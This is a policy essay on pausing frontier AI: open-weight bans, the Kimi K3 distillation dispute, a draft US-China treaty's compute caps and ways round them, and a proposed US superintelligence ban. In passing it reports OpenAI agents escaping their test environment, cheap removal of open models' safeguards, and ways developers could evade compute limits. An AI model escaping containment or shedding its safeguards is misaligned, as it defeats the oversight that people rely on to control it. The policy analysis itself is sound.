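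A delay of a few months by itself gains very little for supporters of a moratorium who mainly fear losing control of AI. An American ban on open weights would make more sense as part of an agreement with China, or as an offer to stop releasing them if China does too.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

In the summer of 2026, the United States came close to trying to keep Chinese weights out instead. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had built the model by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Moonshot had allegedly used a platform designed to avoid detection and gained access to export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions and of addition to the Entity List, a register of parties that American firms often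 need a licence to supply.

Stout points out that these accusations concern fraudulent access and smuggled chips. Moonshot could have committed both alleged offences while keeping Kimi K3's weights private, so a ban on open weights would not address them. Stout is right about the offences, but publishing the weights limits what a court can do afterwards. If a court found that a company had built a hosted model from stolen answers, it could order the company to switch the model off, but Moonshot could not switch off copies of Kimi K3 that other people run.

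Existing American law is also poorly suited to stopping downloads. As Stout explains, the Entity List restricts what American firms may supply to a listed company but doesn't stop Americans from downloading from it. Export rules generally don't cover freely published software. The main emergency sanctions law exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

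The Entity List does little to restrict open weights. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was already on the list, yet Hugging Face's staff could download its GLM-5.2 and use it to analyse the July break-in. A statute written to restrict open weights might do more, but according to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models that summer and decided against it.

### The House report on Chinese models

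On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House Select Committee on China compare these models to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

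The investigators found that companies were already using the models heavily. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US servers to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

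The Huawei comparison is only partly convincing. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers can keep using them without the developer's help and without sending data to China, but it may come to depend on newer versions. The chairmen note that some new licences make large commercial users negotiate separate agreements. They also argue that models are harder to trace than equipment, since people can rename them and build them into other products.

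The chairmen also worry about hacking. They cite public reports that an attacker breached several South Korean financial institutions in September and October with a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. They say it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. Their main evidence is that an American developer found Z.ai's newest model comparable to Mythos Preview, which was about five months older. Five months isn't much shorter than six, and Epoch AI's later estimate was longer. The models' current abilities are a stronger reason for concern than a narrowing gap.

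The chairmen don't propose banning open weights. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and starting an initiative to build American open models. The initiative could make American companies less dependent on China. But it would work against a moratorium by adding to the supply of strong weights that anyone, including Chinese developers, can alter. The chairmen could reply that the weights will be available either way, and that it is better for American companies to build the ones people use.

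In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), a report by the Chinese state-media outlet Global Times, Chinese industry experts called the investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The warning about costs is plausible even if the investigation isn't politically driven, given how long DoorDash thought a replacement could take.

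### Would China agree to stop?

China has strong reasons to keep releasing open weights. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. A US congressional commission concluded that openness helps Chinese companies "innovate close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints", as quoted in The News International's *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. China would lose more from a ban than the United States, whose leading companies mostly sell closed models.

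But in July 2026 Beijing talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Officials wanted to protect national security and keep control of the technology. Any limits that followed didn't stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3 later that month and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

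Weights published in one country are available everywhere. If China seriously restricted foreign access to its best models, its developers would have to keep the weights private. China and the United States might therefore agree to limit open releases, China to guard its technology and the United States to slow the spread of hacking tools. Such an agreement would be easier to check than a limit on training, because releases are public. It would not stop either country from building dangerous models in secret.

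### How legal texts treat a release

A law that regulates the sale of AI might miss a developer who gives a model away. Senator Josh Hawley's bill (S. 2938), introduced in September 2025, defines "deploy" to cover selling a system, letting outsiders use it and publishing it as open source, according to LegisLetter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill applies only to models above a compute threshold, whose developers would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over materials such as code, training data and weights on request. Developers who deployed a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

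As LegisLetter describes it, the bill requires developers to take part in the programme before release but doesn't set a pass mark. A developer could apparently receive an alarming result and publish anyway, unless the government had other powers to prevent it. That is a serious gap for open weights, because officials couldn't recall the model afterwards. A daily fine also suits hosted models better, because a company can end the violation by switching the model off but can't take back published weights. The bill had not advanced beyond referral to a Senate committee.

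Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, a developer who publishes a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or provide information to companies that build on the model. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The licence has to let people use, change and redistribute the model freely, so a licence that requires large companies to negotiate a separate agreement probably wouldn't qualify.

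The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so developers of the most capable open models have the same duties as developers of closed ones, including assessing and reducing those risks. The Act does not ban publishing weights. But reducing a model's risks is difficult once other people hold copies that the developer can't update, so a cautious developer might decide not to publish.

### Weights that are already public

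A new ban would come too late for models that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had taken more compute to train than their treaty would allow. Many had open weights, and the researchers accept that governments can't feasibly stop people from using those. There are now more such models, including stronger ones, and every release before an agreement adds to their number.

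The draft treaty is meant to stop people from making large improvements to these models. It treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, and forbids post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no approval.

How much could someone do within these limits? Some of the changes described earlier give an idea:

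| Change to a finished model | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|
| Adding a plugin or scaffold | None |
| Teaching Toolformer to use five tools | 10^19 FLOP |
| O'Brien's team's attempt to restore filtered biology knowledge | 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Removing safeguards for $3,000 | 5 × 10^21 FLOP |

The third figure is the product of 6.9 billion parameters, 300 million tokens and six operations per parameter per token. The last is based on the House committee's statement that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need 7.3 days, or about 2,800 chip-hours, to perform 10^22 operations. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, $3,000 would buy a little over half that many operations.

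All of these changes fit below even the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP. Teaching a model the size of Toolformer to use tools takes about a ten-thousandth of the compute the cap allows. Larger models take more compute to alter, but for a model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token, 10^23 FLOP is enough for further training on about 330 billion tokens, over a thousand times as much text as O'Brien's team used.

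The cap would be more effective against upgrades that need a lot of compute. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training an existing model, V3. Scher and colleagues estimate the total compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and 3 × 10^24 for V3. The difference is ten times the cap, although both figures are rounded and the real difference could be much smaller. A treaty like this might therefore have blocked that upgrade. It would be less likely to stop someone from copying such an upgrade with far less compute, by training an open model on a stronger model's answers. Training the same hypothetical 50-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of answers would take only 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

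The post-training cap would also be harder to enforce than the treaty's main limit of 10^24 FLOP. The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s or their equivalent, would need two years to reach the main limit, which makes secret training impractical. But it would reach the post-training cap in 73 days. The draft also applies the cap to each run separately, with no rule for adding up several runs on the same model, so someone could argue that ten runs just below the cap are all legal.

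The limit on unmonitored chips may accidentally protect better than the cap. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which would probably put a normal installation in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would at least know someone was running a large model. But people can compress a model or run it slowly on fewer chips, and smaller models keep improving.

The cap still belongs in a treaty because it would make it harder for a company to turn an old open model into a much stronger one. But it can't make a published model safe if plugins and a little fine-tuning are enough to make that model dangerous. Governments would then have to restrict who could run the model, and Scher and colleagues accept that controls on inference would be more invasive than controls on training. To avoid those controls, a moratorium has to stop such a model before anyone publishes it.

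## Can the stopping point be an amount of training compute?

Officials who want to stop a dangerous model before anyone publishes it need a rule they can apply before there is a model to test. They can ask how large the model will be and how much text the developer will train it on. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP, which officials can compare with a legal limit before the run starts.

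### Why drafters count operations

Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and their supply chain runs through a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. A better training algorithm would be harder to track because it can fit in an email.

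A compute limit would also not affect most developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and that they do so only once or twice a year.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, give a further reason for a compute limit. Evaluators test for the dangers they have thought of, so a model can pass every test and still be dangerous in some other way. A compute limit doesn't require anyone to name the danger in advance, but it also blocks large models that would have been harmless.

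*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what lawmakers care about and what they can measure. Compute is easy to measure, but it is only a rough indicator of how dangerous a model is.

### The numbers in laws and bills

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. American rules mostly use 10^26. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above that size from October 2023 until January 2025, according to Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which partly addresses the complaint that compute limits miss small specialised models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also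 use 10^26, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Two bills in Congress also use training-compute thresholds: Senator Hawley's S. 2938, which would create a compulsory federal testing programme, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. The July 2026 version of Trahan's bill requires a developer to add the compute from any later "substantial modification" to the original total, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

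| Rule | Training compute | What applies above it | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | European Commission |
| S. 2938 | 10^26 FLOP | Compulsory federal testing | Congress |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | 10^26 FLOP | Public reports, with audits for large developers | Regulator, who may raise it |
| Draft treaty | 10^22 FLOP | Approval by inspectors | Technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes |
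| Draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition | Technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes |

Only the treaty uses compute as a stopping point. The EU and American thresholds determine which developers have to file reports, assess risks or accept tests. Developers that comply can keep training larger models, and many already have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

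Current laws also make little use of inspectors' ability to check compute through chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU and American rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. Self-reported figures may be enough for a reporting duty, but two rival countries that had each promised to stop would want stronger verification.

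### What the draft treaty would do

Scher and colleagues designed their treaty around this distrust. A developer could carry out training runs of up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to report its plans beforehand and show officials all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Officials could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model's abilities worried them.

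The treaty would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP. The technical body that administers it could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A lower cap would apply to further training of existing models.

The treaty's definitions close some loopholes. A "training run" includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training on graded attempts) and large searches for the best settings. Developers also couldn't halve their count by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, because the treaty counts the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

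To make the limits enforceable, countries would have 120 days to place every chip cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in declared facilities. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work to check that nobody was secretly training a model. If they couldn't be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors would also track new chips, and any chip factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop production.

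Companies could keep running existing models in these facilities. Scher and colleagues present this as a reason to join the treaty, since members would refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside it. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware. A badly placed line could therefore do much more harm than a badly chosen reporting threshold.

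Scher and colleagues say their numbers are guesses. They chose 10^24 FLOP because it was slightly less than the compute used to train strong models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3. They didn't expect models trained with that much compute to be dangerous with the methods of the time, and they wanted a margin in case those methods improved. They "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities" of the finished system, but nobody can confidently predict these before training.

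They also cite arms control. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits low enough that navies had to scrap ships they already owned. These are good precedents for a numerical limit, even one below what countries can already build. But the energy of a 150-kiloton explosion doesn't change over time, while developers can train a better model each year with the same 10^24 operations.

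### What sixteen chips can do

The limit on chip clusters and the limits on training fit together. One H100 can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 16 of them can perform about 1.58 × 10^16.

- A week has 604,800 seconds. Multiplying by 1.58 × 10^16 gives 9.6 × 10^21 operations, or roughly 10^22.
- Dividing 10^24 by 1.58 × 10^16 gives 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years.

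Chips don't reach full speed in a real training run. Scher and colleagues get the same times by assuming that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, but run at half their maximum speed. The cluster limit therefore makes it hard to evade the prohibition, but not the monitoring threshold.

At the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in under three hours. The treaty therefore requires continuous monitoring of declared facilities, because an inspector who came once a month could easily miss a forbidden run.

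Hidden clusters are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, or more than 600 times the treaty's limit. For smaller sites, governments would need sales records, informants and inspections. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Intelligence agencies could surely do better, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public information. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the limit has to be lowered, finding hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

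### How quickly would the limit go out of date?

A compute limit would have to fall if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. This is called algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as the proposed treaty assumes, it would fall by a factor of 3^5, or 243, in five years. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then produce a model as good as one that had needed about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP when the treaty began. A limit that sounded very strict at first would by then allow models as capable as the best that the largest training runs of 2025 could have produced.

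Officials could lower the limit each year to keep the permitted capability constant. They would also have to shrink the largest cluster that owners can keep unregistered, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years, inspectors would be looking for machines weaker than a single H100.

The threefold rate is based on models released between 2012 and 2023. Most newer estimates that include post-training are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses that the rate is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the treaty, studied models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He got a sixteenfold or sixtyfold rate from the same data, depending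 on how he combined the results for different levels of capability.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Time until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.6 to 6.6 years |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 2 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 years |

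All of these rates are uncertain. Developers often don't publish their training compute, and fitting trend lines to a handful of models can give absurd results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that one such method, used carelessly, would show compute needs falling by a factor of 5^12 (about 244 million) a year. The lower figure has independent support from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which used the falling price of running open models to estimate algorithmic progress at about threefold a year.

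Scher's high rates measure catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an already achieved level of capability falls. One way to catch up is to distill a stronger model, and a moratorium would stop the supply of new ones, so catch-up might slow down.

A compute limit might also slow algorithmic progress directly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some improvements save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Some progress that seemed to come from many new inventions may therefore have come from developers using a few inventions at larger scales, which a treaty would prevent. Ho thinks the evidence is suggestive but weak, because the experiments went no higher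 than 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolated to 10^23. He also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

A fixed limit could lose most of its force in about two years, so the power to revise it matters as much as the starting number. The FRONTIER Act would let its regulator raise the threshold, which suits a reporting law meant to cover only the largest developers. A moratorium would need the power to lower it. Under S. 2938, even the Energy Secretary's proposals for a new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The EU is more flexible, since the Commission can update its threshold without a full vote of Parliament.

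The treaty would be faster still, because its director-general could lower the limit immediately if delay posed a security risk. But the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it, so either country could keep the limit too high by doing nothing.

### Can developers get round the limit?

Even if algorithms stopped improving, a developer could try to make a model more capable in ways that a limit on training compute doesn't count, such as using more compute for inference. Reasoning models often give better answers when they can work on a problem for longer, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that on some benchmarks these models were as large an improvement as the Transformer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found none that attached any duty to inference.

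Peter Barnett, who also helped write the treaty, replies to this objection in *The Closing Window* (2026). He argues that if a model needs a great deal of inference to become dangerous, it may need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. This argument is weaker for a model that needs only a little inference to be dangerous, since Barnett notes that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. His reply therefore works only if the limit is low enough to stop anyone from training such a model.

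Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because it can make a smaller model better than a larger one. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A limit between the two would have allowed the newer model and forbidden the older one. The draft treaty counts reinforcement learning as training, so a developer couldn't use it to evade the limit openly. But the model produces huge numbers of practice attempts during this training, and the draft doesn't specify whether the operations used to produce them count. If they don't, a developer could do far more training than the official total would show. Adding a sentence to the definitions to say that these operations count would fix this.

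A developer can also save compute through distillation. Epoch AI cites an early case in which a small model kept 97% of a larger one's ability for 3% of the original training compute. Inspectors could refuse a run above 10^22 FLOP if they found a stronger model's answers in its training data, but they wouldn't see the data for smaller runs. The treaty would protect against distillation mainly by preventing anyone from training stronger models to copy. Developers could still copy models that already exist, so distillation might spread today's best abilities widely without improving them much.

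Rahman, who also works at MIRI, calculated that a well-funded developer could exceed the limit by spreading a training run over many clusters, each too small to require registration. The proposed remedy is to limit a cluster's memory as well as its speed, and the treaty's definition of a cluster now includes both limits.

Some small models are also more capable than their training compute would suggest. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does much better on a broad test of knowledge than GPT-3, which is five years older, although Epoch AI puts their training compute at about the same level. Under the treaty, officials would test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and lower the limits if the models turned out to be more capable than expected. This is a sensible use of the monitored range, because officials would learn from real models instead of relying on a forecast. But they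 would learn nothing about models below 10^22 FLOP, including any small biology model that someone might use to design a weapon. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they are mainly trying to prevent superintelligence.

Despite these objections, a compute limit is still useful for stopping the largest training runs, provided that officials keep lowering it as methods improve. But they can't conclude that a model is safe just because the company stayed below the limit.

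### Why the treaty also restricts research

Officials can't keep lowering the limit forever. If the compute needed to train a dangerous model kept falling, people could eventually train one on a home computer, and a register of chip clusters would not help. Scher and colleagues therefore want to slow research that reduces the compute needed for training.

They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could come with little warning. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs few specialised chips, which would make a limit based on chips nearly useless.

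The treaty would restrict four kinds of research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI systems
- methods for training across many sites or evading the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would divide this work into "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" research, which member countries couldn't fund, teach or publish. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it didn't advance general abilities.

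Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. The ban on publishing would be especially hard to reconcile with free speech. They cite American nuclear law, which treats some information about weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. But the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Machine learning would be harder to restrict than nuclear weapons research, since universities everywhere teach it and people use it for thousands of ordinary purposes.

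Officials would also struggle to define which research is forbidden. If a hospital laboratory found a cheaper way to train a model that reads X-rays, and the same method made general-purpose models cheaper to train, officials would have to decide whether the laboratory could publish it. A ban broad enough to stop every dangerous idea would also hold back useful work in medicine and science.

Enforcement would depend on watching people. The treaty suggests interviewing researchers, tracking their employment and placing American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Tracking so few people is plausible, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and a small group with a new idea and ordinary computers could escape notice.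 Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes.

A compute limit might slow research enough that governments would not need to forbid whole subjects. A University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and ran some small tests for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, and found that the most important improvements had needed a lot of compute to develop and check. If that remains true, researchers limited to 10^24 FLOP would find fewer large improvements. Barnett still thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. One reason to take him seriously is that developers can improve training data without a frontier-scale run.

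A California bill, SB 27, takes a less intrusive approach. It would let a very large developer use only a fixed share of its compute for frontier research and development, including experiments and AI agents that do research. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on such research and development in the past year. Lifland and his co-authors support the bill and advised one of its sponsoring organisations.

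An auditor could check how a company divides its compute without judging which ideas are dangerous or reading anyone's papers. But because the cap is a share of the company's total compute, it would grow as the company added data centres. It also wouldn't stop an improvement that a few people could find with very little compute.

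## Can the stopping point be defined by what a system can do?

Officials limit training compute because large runs tend to produce models with dangerous abilities. A law could instead restrict models that have those abilities. It would leave a large, harmless model alone and still apply to a small, dangerous one, and nobody would have to lower the compute limit each year as training methods improved. But someone would have to find out which of these abilities each system has, preferably before the system uses them.

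Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom had bills to ban superintelligent AI in September 2026. Sanders and Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), on 23 September.

### What the American bill forbids

The bill combines a temporary pause, which depends on compute, with a permanent ban, which depends on ability.

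The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system publicly.

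The permanent ban covers two kinds of superintelligence: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It also covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed characteristics include the ability to:

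- get round restrictions to hack into computers
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions
- automate or greatly accelerate AI research

As Del Schlangen explained in the magazine Reason in November 2026, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of these, and using it only inside the company would count as deploying it. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years in some cases. The sponsors compare this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and in their summary they also threaten companies with a "corporate death penalty".

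So the bill's reach depends much less on its definition of superintelligence than on the list of precursors.

### How much better than a person?

The definition is still worth examining, because other countries may copy it. It sets a much lower bar than the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, because a system could be better than people at most tasks and still be very bad at many others.

A court would also need to know which people to compare the model with, and on which tasks. Suppose officials list 100 tasks, and a model beats the average adult on 80 of them but beats the leading expert on only 30. It's superintelligent by the first comparison and well short by the second. If officials then replace 25 of its best tasks with physical or social ones that it does badly, it beats the average adult on only 55. Replacing six more would reduce that to 49, less than half, and make the model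 legal.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI ability doesn't lie on a single scale, so excellent results on one kind of task don't establish broad ability, and a silly mistake doesn't rule it out. This is a problem for any law that counts the domains in which a system does well. A developer could cite the silly mistakes and a prosecutor the excellent results, but neither kind of evidence would settle whether the system has broad ability.

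The sponsors seem to have raised the threshold slightly while drafting the bill. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence in a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as matching or exceeding human performance across a broad range of domains. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of thinking. Under the summary's definition, a prosecutor could have quoted Brockman as evidence that the product was already illegal. The introduced bill's definition uses the word "exceeds", according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, so a system that only equals people would fall outside it.

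In a television clip on Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar also describes superintelligence as AI too powerful for people to control or turn off. This is closer to what most supporters fear, but it's a different test, because whether people can control a system depends on their security as well as on its abilities. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July, although few people would call them superintelligent. A well-guarded system might beat people at most tasks and never get out, but the bill would still ban it for its ability alone.

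The part of the definition about disempowering humanity comes closest to the real danger, but nobody can test it directly. Evaluators would have to use substitutes, such as simulated attacks on power grids, and argue about how much a successful simulated attack proves.

### What "easily modified" would mean

The summary of 3 September also covered systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities. Stan, Roll Call and Cappelletti all describe the introduced bill's definition without that phrase. Whether a law includes it matters a great deal for plugins and open weights.

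Without the phrase, a developer could argue that officials should judge the system as built. It could leave out a code runner, keep the scaffold simple and rely on customers to add both. With the phrase, the developer would have to consider what other people could readily do:

- Anyone can connect a common plugin in minutes, so officials would judge every model as if it had one.
- Building a very good scaffold takes skill, but copying a published one is easy. Once Zeng's team had described its scaffold for the ARC-AGI-3 games, other people could build one like it with much less work.
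- Removing refusals from an open model can cost a few thousand dollars. Refusals would therefore count for almost nothing when officials judged a model with published weights.

This is the right way to think about a finished model, and OpenAI tested gpt-oss in much the same way before publishing it. But "easily" is vague. It could mean an afternoon's work for a student or a month's work for a well-funded team. What counts as easy would also change over time, so a model could be legal in March and illegal in June because someone else had published a better scaffold. If possession were also a crime, everyone with a copy of the weights would then hold a banned system through no act of their own.

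A drafter could fix some of this by defining "easily" with a budget. For example, the law could cover anything a competent team could achieve with $100,000, 10^22 FLOP of further training and publicly known methods. Evaluators could run that test, and officials would need the power to repeat it as methods improved.

### Are today's models already illegal?

Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw current frontier AI. His best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, which said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are abilities on the bill's list.

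A court would start from the bill's text, not a press release, but the listed traits are so loosely worded that the text may not help developers much. A poker program deceives humans whenever it bluffs. GPT-6 Astra wrote itself new tools while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, which a prosecutor could call modifying its own functions. Almost any competent chemistry tutor would give some help to someone designing a weapon. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence narrows the list only if someone knows what would lead to it.

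The bill's new department is supposed to grant charters for advanced systems once it has written its rules. If Schlangen is right and nearly every advanced system has at least one forbidden trait, the department would have almost nothing to charter, and the temporary pause would in practice be permanent.

Roll Call reports that Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. That is a fair answer for specialised medical software but a weak one for a general model that can both help with drug discovery and hack. Sanders took a harder line on the same day, saying it was irresponsible to let companies make their products more advanced if their leaders acknowledged losing control. A supporter who agrees with Sanders may think the law should do what Schlangen reads it as doing. In that case, the bill's sponsors ought to tell voters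 that it would withdraw products they already use.

Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties reach reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, people are generally reckless if they know about a serious risk and take it anyway without a good reason. Penalising recklessness seems reasonable for someone who might release a dangerous system, but AI developers now write long reports about what their next model might be able to do. A developer that recorded a risk of hacking ability might be supplying evidence against itself, while a less careful one could say it never knew. The bill would work better with a safe harbour that protected developers from prosecution if they found a forbidden trait, stopped work, secured the weights and told the department within a few days.

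Each trait needs an amount, a comparison and a test. For example, a hacking trait could be defined as completing a specified 32-step network attack at least once in ten attempts. That definition would be clear enough for an inspector to apply, but the law would come late, because Kimi K3 did this in July 2026 and people have already downloaded its weights.

### Can a law ban something that doesn't exist?

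Other critics make nearly the opposite complaint. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that runaway superintelligence is a science fiction trope and that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist". Daniel Castro makes a similar argument in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. He calls such bans speculative and would rather have governments monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems.

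The Persuasion line is wrong as a general rule about law. Many countries banned human cloning before anyone had cloned a person, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit when there were none. But a scientist knows whether an experiment is an attempt to clone a person, while an AI developer training a larger model may not know whether the run is an attempt at superintelligence, since it could instead produce a better office assistant.

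Castro's alternative works well for dangers that cause small accidents before large ones. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, alerted both companies and lawmakers to a weakness without causing a catastrophe. Incident monitoring helps much less with a failure that nobody can recover from. Castro and the sponsors probably disagree mainly about how much warning to expect.

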